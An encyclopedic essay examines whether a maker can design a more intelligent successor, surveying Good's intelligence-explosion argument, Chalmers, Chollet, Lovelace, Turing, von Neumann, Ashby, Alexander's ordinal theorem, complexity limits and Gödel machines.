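# Can an intelligence create a more intelligent successor? The arguments from fuel, tools and evolution

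## One better successor, a chain of them, and an accelerating chain

Whether a mind can create something more intelligent than itself is a question for philosophy and, since the arrival of electronic computers, for engineering. If people could design a machine more intelligent than they are, that machine might be able to design a still more intelligent one, and the process might continue. Some philosophers and computer scientists expect it to raise machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Others think it cannot start or would soon run out of improvements to make.

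The maker is the person, group of people or machine that designs a new system, and the successor is that system. Three claims about them are often treated as one. The one-step claim is that a maker can produce a successor more intelligent than itself. The chain claim is that the successor can do the same, and so on for many generations. The acceleration claim is that the chain speeds up, so that capability grows faster and faster for some time.

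Each of these claims can be true without the next. Suppose a team of engineers has a design skill of 100 on some agreed scale and builds a machine with a skill of 110. The one-step claim is then true. But the machine may find no design better than its own, because the engineers' method has reached its limit. Skill then stops at 110 and the chain claim is false. Suppose instead that every machine can design another that scores 10 points higher, and that each design takes a year. The chain claim is then true, but skill rises by a constant 10 points a year. It accelerates only if the gains grow or the design time shrinks. If the first machine takes twelve months to design its successor, the next takes six and the one after that takes three, the yearly rate of gain doubles with each generation.

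### Good's argument

The best-known case for all three claims comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician and a colleague of Alan Turing. Stafforini quotes a 1959 lecture in which Good remarked that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1962) then imagined educating a machine, teaching it how its own parts fit together, and asking it for a larger and more economical design. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the version most often cited, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

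Good needed only a few sentences for this. With the steps that he left unstated, the argument runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than the people who designed it.
4. A better designer can produce a better machine, so the ultraintelligent machine can design a successor more intelligent than itself.
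5. That successor is a better designer again, so it can do the same, and so can its successors for many generations.
6. The gains are large enough, and come quickly enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

The one-step claim appears in step 1, where the makers are people, and again in step 4, where the maker is a machine. Anyone who thinks that nothing can create something more intelligent than itself therefore rejects the argument at step 1. Step 5 is the chain claim, and step 6 adds acceleration.

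In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) looked for places in the argument where an opponent could resist. He divided step 1 into building a machine as intelligent as a person and then building one more intelligent than any person. Some critics deny that even the first machine is possible. J. R. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, shows that no machine can equal the human mind, and Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer can reproduce human thought. Chalmers answered that the successor need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain works by some other physical process, people might build a device that uses the same process.

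Chalmers argued that going from creating an equal to creating a superior depends on an "extendible method", one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level minds, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain is not extendible either, since even a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent of the step from equal to superior has to say that humans happen to be at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of the intelligence they can create. Chalmers found neither suggestion very plausible, though he did not claim to have ruled them out.

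Steps 2 and 3 look easy to accept because Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes skill in design. A machine might outdo everyone at physics and poetry but design poor computers, and by Good's definition it would not be ultraintelligent. This moves the difficulty to step 1, where people must build a machine that excels at design as well as everything else.

Chalmers thought step 5 was the most promising place to resist the argument. It rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He illustrated how this might fail with a gain of 10 per cent that leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this endless series is more intelligent than its maker, but the compounded gains level off about 21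 per cent above the starting point. An endless chain may therefore still yield a very modest total gain, and Good's conclusion needs gains that do not shrink in this way.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenged step 6. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may come near the human level. But he argued that research usually gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made, and that a period of fast growth is little evidence that such growth will last while intelligence increases many times over. He also pointed out that "accelerating" is ambiguous. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in equal periods adds more each time, but its percentage growth is constant. An explosion in which the percentage rate also rises is a much stronger claim and needs much stronger evidence.

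The whole argument concerns what machines would be able to do. Chalmers set aside what he called defeaters: disasters, a lack of motivation, or people or machines deliberately preventing the next step. A machine that could design its superior but declined to would end the chain without disproving the chain claim.

### What "more intelligent" can mean

In its weakest sense, "more intelligent" means better at one task. Chess programs show that the one-step claim is true in this sense. The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, but their program did in 1997. Nobody concluded that Deep Blue was generally more intelligent than its makers. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) remarks that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Deep Blue also could not design another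 chess program, so its victory has no bearing on the chain claim.

The dispute is mostly about successors that are better in a broader sense, across most tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) discusses Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Performance across those environments is hard to combine into one score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that any overall score depends on how much weight each kind of task gets, and that for every plausible weighting there is another, equally plausible, that gives a very different result. They expect AI systems to be far above people at some tasks and below them at others, and to make odd errors even where they are strong.

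François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library for machine learning, took a more radical position in a 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". He denied that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with an example about guessing coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias but poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. Its estimate approaches the bias of any coin, and after a couple of hundred tosses it nearly matches the fixed rule on the 73 per cent coin. A person can also notice a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's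 rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. None of this would help in a world without patterns, but our world has them, and some problem-solvers in it are more general than others.

Yudkowsky's example answers Chollet's theorem, but it does not fully answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel. It ranks two systems when one does about as well as the other nearly everywhere and much better in many places. Where each has large strengths that the other lacks, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent overall. Chalmers proposed avoiding this problem by replacing intelligence with a particular capacity, chosen so that more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming skill is one candidate. The chain claim then becomes a claim about programming skill, and whether scientific reasoning or anything else improves along with it is a separate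 question. This makes the claim clearer, but it also means that each better programmer in the chain would not necessarily be more intelligent overall.

A successor might also be equally good while using fewer resources. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) counted this as greater intelligence, because they measured intelligence as the power to bring about preferred outcomes divided by the resources used. Ray Kurzweil's definition, quoted in the essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, includes time among those resources, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast would be more intelligent. Chalmers stipulated that extra speed with no other change does not count. Under either definition, the price of a machine affects what its owners can do with it. The notes for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* distinguish a machine that matches a person at any price from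 one that matches a person at a person's price. The first may be only of scientific interest if it is expensive, but the second can be copied and set to work in large numbers, perhaps on designing its successor.

### One person, a community or a civilisation

In his essay, Chollet also argues from the record so far. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He specified that he meant a single brain, working alone, over a single lifetime. But modern computers come from research communities that inherit mathematics, libraries, laboratories and factories. Chollet himself stressed this inheritance, and in the summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he placed most human intelligence in civilisation rather than in the individual brain.

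In a passage that Oberbrunner quotes in *Morning Coffee*, Chollet went on to speak of superhuman AIs that people might develop collectively over centuries, but denied that those AIs could develop anything greater than themselves. He thus accepted, at least for the sake of discussion, that a civilisation can produce a successor more intelligent than any person, but rejected the chain claim for a machine that works on its own.

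The same distinction reveals a gap in Good's argument. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but a machine built by a thousand engineers could be better at engineering than each of them without being better than all of them working together with their equipment. Step 3 requires the machine to be a better designer than whoever actually designed it. Nick Bostrom, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, distinguished these standards, saying that a system might first match one human being and only later the combined intellect of humanity.

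The first of two ways to close the gap is to compare a community of machines with a community of people. Yudkowsky thought it did not matter whether an intelligence consists of one agent or a hundred, provided that the whole pursues its goals coherently. If the machine's owners can afford a thousand copies and give them the same libraries and factories that people have, the machines have the advantage. This argument depends on the cost of the copies and on whether they work together as well as people do.

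The other way is to let the machine join the community that built it. The engineers and the machine then build the next generation together, and may succeed where neither would alone. A chain of this kind could run for many generations without any machine being able to design its successor by itself, so Chollet's remark about lone brains is not an objection to it. But if the machine contributes little, the chain is hard to distinguish from ordinary technical progress, so it matters how much of the research AI systems do. Researchers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next, whether or not people still take part.

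### The main positions

The most restrictive position is that a maker cannot create something more capable than itself, because it cannot put more into its product than it has. On this view, any ability a machine displays must already have been present in its designers or in what they gave it. If that is right, the one-step claim is false, and so are the other two, which depend on it.

A rival view is that makers do not have to supply the intelligence of their products, because they can release it. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956), compares an intelligence amplifier to a steam engine, whose operator uses a little effort to work the controls and feed the fire, and so directs a far larger natural source of power.

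Others start from the fact that people build tools that outperform them, such as cranes that lift more and calculators that add faster. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, stresses that it takes an enormous collection of existing tools to build each new one, which then joins the collection. On this view, machines have long helped make better machines, but those who hold it disagree about whether AI will change the pace.

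Both sides can appeal to evolution. Chalmers reasoned that a process without foresight produced human intelligence, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce its equal much faster. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Sceptics can answer that those apes designed nothing, and that evolution may have needed a history too long and too lucky for anyone to repeat.

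## The case that nothing can make something more intelligent than itself

Most things people make can do far less than people can. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay by *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly on his blog, The Technium, gives the examples of puppets that cannot breathe and statues that cannot reproduce. Kelly asks where the intelligence of a machine cleverer than its makers would come from, since it surely cannot come from their relative stupidity. One old answer, that it could not come from anywhere, rests on a general principle about causes.

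### The principle that a cause contains its effect

Descartes (1641), in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, thought it obvious that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. He reasoned that an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and a cause cannot give what it does not have. Only something that contains everything in a stone can produce a stone. Descartes used this principle to argue that God exists. He had an idea of an infinite being, judged that a finite mind could not be its source, and concluded that it must have come from an infinite being.

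The argument against a more intelligent successor has the same form. If a machine has more intelligence than its maker, the surplus seems to have come from nothing. But Descartes spoke of the *total* cause, and an engineer is only part of the cause of a machine, along with its materials, the laws of physics and the work of earlier engineers. He also allowed a cause to contain its effect "in a higher form". On his account, God can make things hot without being hot. If an engineer built a machine more intelligent than herself, a follower of Descartes could likewise say that she had contained its intelligence in a higher form, so nobody can tell in advance from his principle what a maker is able to produce.

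Descartes's scale of reality is also very coarse. He ranked substances above their qualities and an infinite substance above finite ones. An engineer and a machine are both finite, so this ranking puts neither above the other. The argument needs a further premise, that a maker can pass on intelligence but never produce more of it, and some quantities do not behave like that. Rubbing two cold sticks together can make them much hotter than any part of the person rubbing them, even though this creates no energy. The causal principle gives no reason to think that intelligence is like energy rather than temperature.

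The argument from design, which infers a designer from the apparent design of the natural world, rests on a similar principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* traces the argument to the Greeks and quotes Cleanthes, a character in David Hume's dialogues on religion, who calls the world "one great machine" made of countless smaller ones. According to the editor's introduction to Ashby's papers, the argument depends on the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. On this view, human intelligence comes from a greater intelligence, and a machine built by people would be less intelligent still. Philo, another of Hume's characters, replies that a tree gives order to the tree that springs from it without knowing that order. Darwin later explained how design could arise without a designer.

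### Doing only what people order

Ada Lovelace applied a more concrete version of the idea to computers in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If programmers write every instruction and the machine only follows them, the programmers seem to be the source of everything it achieves.

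Edgar Allan Poe argued for a stricter limit in 1836, as Yudkowsky (2016) recounts in *Mechanical Turk (example)*. Poe correctly argued that the Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside. He also argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows inevitably from the one before, whereas a chess player has to choose between moves. Poe overlooked that a machine can choose by following a fixed rule.

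Alan Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He took up a version of her remark, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, and replied that machines frequently surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what they would do. He thought the objection assumed that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. A programmer can instruct a machine to multiply two 100-digit numbers without knowing the answer. A machine can therefore produce results its maker did not foresee, but this does not show that the results are better than the maker could achieve, since a faulty machine is surprising too.

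Turing's other answer was that a machine could learn. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports his estimate that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, would need about fifty years to write an adult mind directly. Turing proposed writing a much simpler "child machine" and educating it, which Hall puts at less than 1 per cent of the labour. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets. The programmers would instruct such a machine to learn, but their instructions would not contain what it later learned. Turing added that its teacher would often have very little idea of what was happening inside it.

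Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, though the designer could easily weaken its play. Lovelace's remark fairly describes this kind of control, but a designer can completely control a program and still lose to it.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Turing's paper also contains an early form of the idea that only some minds can produce more than they receive. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the disturbance caused by an incoming neutron dies away, but in a large enough one it keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are below the critical size and return less than one idea for each idea they receive, that a few are above it, and that animal minds are definitely below it.

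The mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar idea by thinking about automata that build other automata. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *John von Neumann*, he observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. For automaton A to build automaton B, A must contain a complete description of B and rules for building it. If the description fills 1,000 pages and the rules fill 200, A must hold 1,200 pages. If B has room for only 1,000 pages and builds something in the same way, the description of its product can fill at most 800. Each generation is simpler than the last, a tendency von Neumann called "degenerative". He noted that living things do not show this tendency. They reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods some of their descendants have become far more complicated.

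His explanation used a machine made of general-purpose parts. A constructor can build whatever a tape of instructions describes, and a copier can duplicate any tape. A control unit runs them in turn, then inserts the copied tape into the new machine. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine builds a duplicate of itself. The tape does not have to describe itself, because the copier reproduces it without interpreting it. If the tape also describes an extra device, every descendant will have that device. Accidental changes to the tape pass to later generations, as mutations do.

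In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a posthumous book based partly on lectures from 1949, von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical level of complexity can produce only simpler automata. Above that level the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that he wanted machines that could do useful tasks as well as reproduce, so that the tasks could become more complex as the machines evolved.

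This removes one reason to think that a product must be simpler than its maker. A constructor of fixed size can build something much larger than itself, given a long enough tape. But something still has to write the tape. Accidents can lengthen it, though most will also make it worse, so the threshold does not explain where a better design comes from.

Complexity in von Neumann's sense is also different from intelligence. A bacterium reproduces itself, which no computer of his time could do, but that does not make the bacterium more intelligent. He insisted that calling an automaton good or bad is meaningless without specifying its surroundings, since a human who does well on the earth's surface would not survive at the bottom of the ocean. He also thought it quite possible that the artificial automata of 1949 were near the limit of what engineers could build without a deeper theory of information,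 though he warned that such statements can sound ridiculous five years later.

### Are people above the threshold?

Kelly applied the idea of a threshold to minds. He argued that a frog could not invent a program that guides a frog-like head to catch flies, and that even a chimpanzee probably could not create a mind. People assume "without any proof" that humanity as a whole is intelligent enough to create its superior. They can vaguely imagine a greater mind and take this as a sign that they can build one. Kelly suggested that people may be hardly better than chimpanzees at creating minds, but have enough imagination to picture a level they cannot reach.

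This argument is better than the causal principle because it allows for the obvious exceptions. Kelly accepted that calculators outperform the people who build them and that evolution has produced greater things from lesser ones. His argument requires only that humans might fall short of the level needed to create a superior mind.

However, frogs and chimpanzees are weak evidence of where that level is. A frog lacks the engineering skills that people have, so it cannot write any program, even one for a mind much simpler than its own. The level might be the point at which a species begins to design complicated things, in which case people passed it long ago, or it might be far above them. Kelly was right that nobody had proved the first possibility, but his animal examples do not support the second. He also called the record of AI bleak, with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as its one glimmer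 of promise, and that assessment is now badly out of date.

Hall asked the same question in more detail: is there a "universal" level of intelligence, at which a learning system can improve itself without limit, and have human beings reached it? Building a machine as intelligent as its makers would not settle this, since the machine might only be able to build another like itself. Like Chalmers, Hall tried to exclude speed from the question. He extrapolated from computing costs that, ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast as a person for the same money. It could read a book in a second, but it might still have the same limits as before.

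Hall's case against universality begins with animals, all of which have a clear ceiling on what they can learn. People also learn in set phases, especially as children, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world, with no runaway improvement. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, listed self-improvement among its topics, but by 2007 every program intended to improve itself had stalled at a disappointing level. Some researchers called the hope of unlimited improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". A more theoretical objection, close to Chollet's, is that the more strongly a learning system favours some hypotheses in advance, the faster it learns and the fewer things it can learn.

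On the other side, Hall cited Ray Solomonoff's mathematical method of prediction, which can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. He also pointed to the gap between people and their nearest relatives. The world had about 100,000 chimpanzees, roughly the number of humans born in eight hours, and Neanderthal technology had barely changed in 100,000 years. Hall thought a gap this large required a difference in kind, and that a general ability to learn would explain it.

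Hall found the argument from the scientific community most convincing. A single scientist has a limited memory and a limited life, and may get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking. A community can try many ways of thinking and keep the ones that work, so it has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall concluded that the scientific community is universal, although the average individual may be just below the threshold.

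The history of science shows that a community can keep learning long after any one member would have stopped. It less clearly shows that a community can improve itself without limit. Over the few centuries of modern science, scientists' knowledge and equipment have grown, but their brains have hardly changed. To conclude that science can produce better minds, Hall must also assume that scientists can learn how minds work and use that knowledge to build superior ones. That may well be true, but the past successes of physics and chemistry do not establish it.

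Hall's conclusion also partly supports the sceptic. If people are universal learners, then with enough time they could understand anything a machine could. Machines might be faster and have larger memories, but Hall expected them to differ from people only in degree. Such a successor could be far more useful than its makers without understanding anything they could never understand.

### Can a chess machine outplay its designer?

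In a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, Ashby asked whether a machine could show more design than its designer had given it. He set aside machines that win by examining every line of play, because they only carry out a known method faster than their designers could.

Brute force is more practical in chess than he believed. In his 1956 paper he imagined a position with ten men on each side, each with about six possible moves. He calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. But he counted as if all ten men moved at once. In chess a player moves only one man per turn, so he has about 60 options. Four turns then allow 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences, which the machine could check in 13 seconds. But each further turn multiplies the time by 60, so looking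 eight turns ahead would take more than five years.

A chess machine needs rough rules for judging positions that it cannot analyse to the end. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where he compared game-playing machines to expert but limited human players, who rely on incomplete strategic evaluations. A machine can improve these rules. Suppose its designer does not know how much a bishop is worth compared with a knight, but gives the machine a procedure for finding out. The machine starts with an arbitrary value, plays a batch of games, alters the value and plays again, keeping the changes that win more often. The final value comes from the results of the games and may be better than the one the designer would have chosen.

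Ashby argued that a machine that can use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put in. In the words of his editor's introduction, the true designer is the explicit designer "together with the environment".

Ashby had already built a device that worked on this principle. His Homeostat consisted of four boxes of electrical components that continually affected one another, and its task was to keep four needles centred. If a bystander rearranged the connections and the needles drifted, the machine changed its internal settings until the needles returned to the centre and stayed there. It drew those settings from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed. A critic could object that he had still supplied all 300,000, and Ashby replied that a designer could use a noisy vacuum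 tube as the source of variation instead.

Someone who agrees with Lovelace can still point out that the designer chose the test, whether it was centring the needles or winning at chess. But setting a test is often much easier than passing it. A beginner can learn to recognise checkmate in a few minutes and may never beat a strong player. This reply is weaker where makers cannot recognise success, and it is not obvious how people would test for an intelligence well beyond their own.

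Ashby's argument refutes the assumption that everything in a machine must come from its maker. It does not refute Descartes's causal principle, because the environment is part of the total cause, but the principle then no longer rules out a successor more intelligent than its maker. In 1956 Ashby returned to the critic who says that a device "can do no more than" its designer can, and added his comparison with the steam engine.

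How much a machine can gain in this way, and how fast, depends on what its tests reveal. A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information. A machine can find the best of a million settings in about 20 tests if each test rules out half the remaining candidates, but it needs about half a million on average if each failure rules out only one. Ashby regarded chess as an awkward case because moving a rook one square can completely change the value of a position, so a near miss is a poor guide to the right answer. He expected most practical problems to be smoother. The environment also has to contain the information the machine needs. A chess machine that plays only against its designer may learn to exploit the designer's bad habits and still lose to everyone else.

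## What formal proofs show about makers and successors

Several writers have tried to settle the question with mathematics. A proof needs exact definitions, so they replace intelligence with a narrower property: the facts a machine knows, the length of its program, or what it can prove about itself. Their conclusions apply to a real maker and its successor only as far as these definitions fit.

### A maker that knows its successor's code

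Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict even the one-step claim. It concerns idealised machines that list mathematical facts forever. Such a machine "knows" a fact if it eventually lists it. Everything it knows is true, and it knows whatever follows logically from what it knows.

Alexander ranks these machines using ordinals, which continue the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω (omega). Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, with ω·2 after all of those and ω² much later. Counting up through the ordinals can go on for ever, but counting down always ends. The first step down from ω must land on a finite number, perhaps a million, which leaves at most a million more steps.

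Alexander connects ordinals with computers by using programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A short loop can print the programs for 0, 1, 2 and every other finite number, so the loop stands for ω. Any program built up in this way is an ordinal program. A machine's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to be ordinal programs.

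Alexander regards this as a measure of intelligence because each big advance requires a new idea. Someone who writes programs for ω + 1, ω + 2 and ω + 3 is repeating one trick, but must notice the pattern to reach ω·2.

Suppose a successor knows the programs for all the finite numbers and no others, so its level is ω. Its maker knows its code, and also knows that it lists only truths. The maker can then reason as follows:

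1. It writes a program P that prints every ordinal program the successor would ever list. To do this it pastes the successor's code into a simulator, which it never has to run.
2. Since the successor lists only truths, everything P prints really is an ordinal program.
3. P is therefore an ordinal program too, and it stands for ω.

The successor knows no program for an ordinal as large as ω, but the maker now does, so the maker's level is at least ω + 1. The same steps work whatever the successor's level is, so the maker's level is always higher.

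If every maker in a chain knows its successor's code and knows that the successor is truthful, the level falls with each generation. A descending sequence of ordinals is always finite, so the chain must end. This holds whether or not ordinals are a good measure of intelligence, since it only rules out an endless series of machines related in this way. It sets no fixed limit on how long a finite series can be. For example, a maker at level ω could have a successor at level one million, which leaves room for up to a million more generations.

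The proof does not require the maker to have made the successor. Alexander allows a machine to learn about ordinals from a mathematics professor it trusts. A student who read a superior machine's code, and learned from a reliable teacher that the machine listed only truths, could likewise name an ordinal that the machine cannot. The theorem therefore describes an advantage that comes from completely understanding and trusting a machine. Alexander's idealised makers have this advantage from the start, because they already know everything they could ever work out. A real maker has to gain that understanding, and may learn a great deal from designing a successor.

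Real successors also differ from their makers in speed and experience. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), Alexander accepted that a successor might be faster and better at solving problems than its maker, perhaps so fast that the maker could not feasibly simulate it. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals would call that successor more intelligent. It might also learn things after its maker had finished building it. Alexander answered in the 2019 paper that the successor would have made only a finite number of observations by any given time, and that someone could tell the maker what they were. But this compares the successor with a better-informed maker than the one that built it. If Ashby's chess designer studied every game his machine had played, he might well become a stronger player.

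The assumption that the maker knows its successor is truthful is even harder to meet. A machine that prints an exact copy of itself has made its equal, which appears to contradict the theorem. Alexander explains that the theorem does not apply, because an idealised machine of this kind cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. A maker willing to build a successor whose truthfulness it cannot guarantee may therefore build an equal, and the theorem does not settle whether it can build a superior.

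Alexander also found an exception for makers who want to trust what they build. Two makers can each write part of the successor's code and keep that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the successor. Neither has to outrank it, because neither knows all its code. He compared this with the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can reproduce forever without an occasional second parent. But if a single earlier machine made both makers, that machine could work out the successor's code and truthfulness, and would therefore outrank it.

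Secrecy is a strange condition for progress, because if the two makers showed each other their work, only the makers' knowledge would change and the successor would run exactly as before. The theorem limits what a successor can know relative to someone who fully understands that successor, not how capable a machine anyone can build.

### What a short program can produce

A different proof concerns the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A file of a million zeros has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. But if someone writes a file by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance that some program at least 10 bits shorter than the file can print it is less than one in a thousand.

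Suppose a maker is a program of length *n* that receives no input and prints its successor. The successor's complexity cannot be more than *n*, because the maker is a program that prints it. If we measure complexity in a different programming language from the maker's, the limit becomes *n* plus a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

A similar limit holds for a whole chain of successors. To reproduce the millionth successor, a programmer needs only the first program, an instruction to repeat the process, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports Matt Mahoney's proof that the complexity of successive programs can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of generations. Yampolskiy took this to mean that a self-improving program could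 gain very little knowledge in practice.

Greater ability does not require greater complexity. Suppose a program of a few hundred lines contains the rules of chess and a method of learning from games against itself. It starts from fixed values, plays a hundred million games and prints a player made up of a billion numbers. This player might beat every human being, yet its complexity is no greater than the length of the program. If the program stopped after one game, it would print a player of much the same complexity that lost to beginners. The difference in ability comes from the amount of computation. Perfect play also has a short description, since a small program could search every possible game to its end, given an enormous amount of time.

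DeepMind's AlphaZero is a real program of this type. Its makers gave it only the rules and a learning method, both simple to describe, and it reached a superhuman standard of play without any human games to learn from. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classical theory misses what such a program learns because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could deduce the best moves from the rules at once and would have nothing to learn from practice.

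Their own measure, epiplexity, is for observers with limited computing power. Among the programs that such an observer can run, one gives the shortest description of some data, counting both the program and the details it fails to predict. The epiplexity of the data is the length of that program. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything by running the rules, but a limited one has to learn how the moving patterns that emerge behave. Those patterns are information that it did not get from the rules alone. In this sense, computing can create information. Finzi and colleagues add that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task, so it doesn't measure intelligence either.

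Computing does not automatically create useful information. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies epiplexity to language models that train on data they generated themselves. This data has to be hard enough that the current model still has something to learn from it, but not so hard that it looks like noise.

Input from the world raises the limit on a successor's complexity. A maker that reads a million bits of measurements can print a successor up to about a million bits more complex than itself. Random digits also count as input, so complexity is a poor measure of ability. A program that adds the results of a thousand coin tosses to each successor makes every generation more complex without making it better at anything.

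Critics of machine creativity have nevertheless relied on this limit. *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* appeared in Mind Matters, which is published by a centre that champions "human exceptionalism". In it, the engineer Eric Holloway tells a fable about a king who wants to buy a machine that never stops inventing. The king's adviser supposes that the shortest recipe for the machine is 100 lines long and that the machine produces 1,000 inventions, each with something new in it. A recipe for all of them must then have at least 1,000 lines, but the machine's 100-line recipe already produces them all, which is a contradiction. Holloway concludes that computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate", and that the human mind therefore cannot be a program.

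The adviser's reasoning works for a machine without input, but it sets a very high standard for novelty. A short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms for geometry. By the adviser's standard, none of those theorems would be new, however long mathematicians took to find them. The machine in the story also makes random choices, which count as input and remove the contradiction. Human inventors receive input too, through their senses, from birth. To show that the mind is not a program, Holloway would have to show that people invent more than their inheritance and experience could supply.

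Yampolskiy sketches an even shorter impossibility proof. Suppose that a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The original program reached the solution by rewriting itself, so it could solve the problem after all. The proof works only if "can solve" covers everything that results from running a program, including what its successors achieve. In that sense, the engineers who built Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess, and no product could outdo its maker. The proof makes the one-step claim false by definition. It has no bearing on whether a successor could solve in an hour a problem that its maker could not solve directly in a lifetime.

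### Proving that a change is an improvement

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes how the machine works. One part of its program handles ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the machine's hardware, surroundings, rewards and initial program. The searcher tries to prove that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected reward over the machine's lifetime than continuing to search. If it succeeds, the machine switches. The new program can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

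The machine must prove that switching to a new program is better than continuing to search, since the search might find an even better one. This requirement let Schmidhuber show that every switch is the best available choice, provided that the axioms are consistent and someone can write the machine's goal as a formula. For the result to hold in the real world, the axioms must also be true, and nobody has a complete set of true axioms about a laboratory or a stock market. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof. If the shortest useful proof takes longer to find than the machine's lifetime, the machine will never improve.

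Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, creates a further difficulty. Suppose a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) can prove that if a particular statement is provable in the system, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 0. So a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

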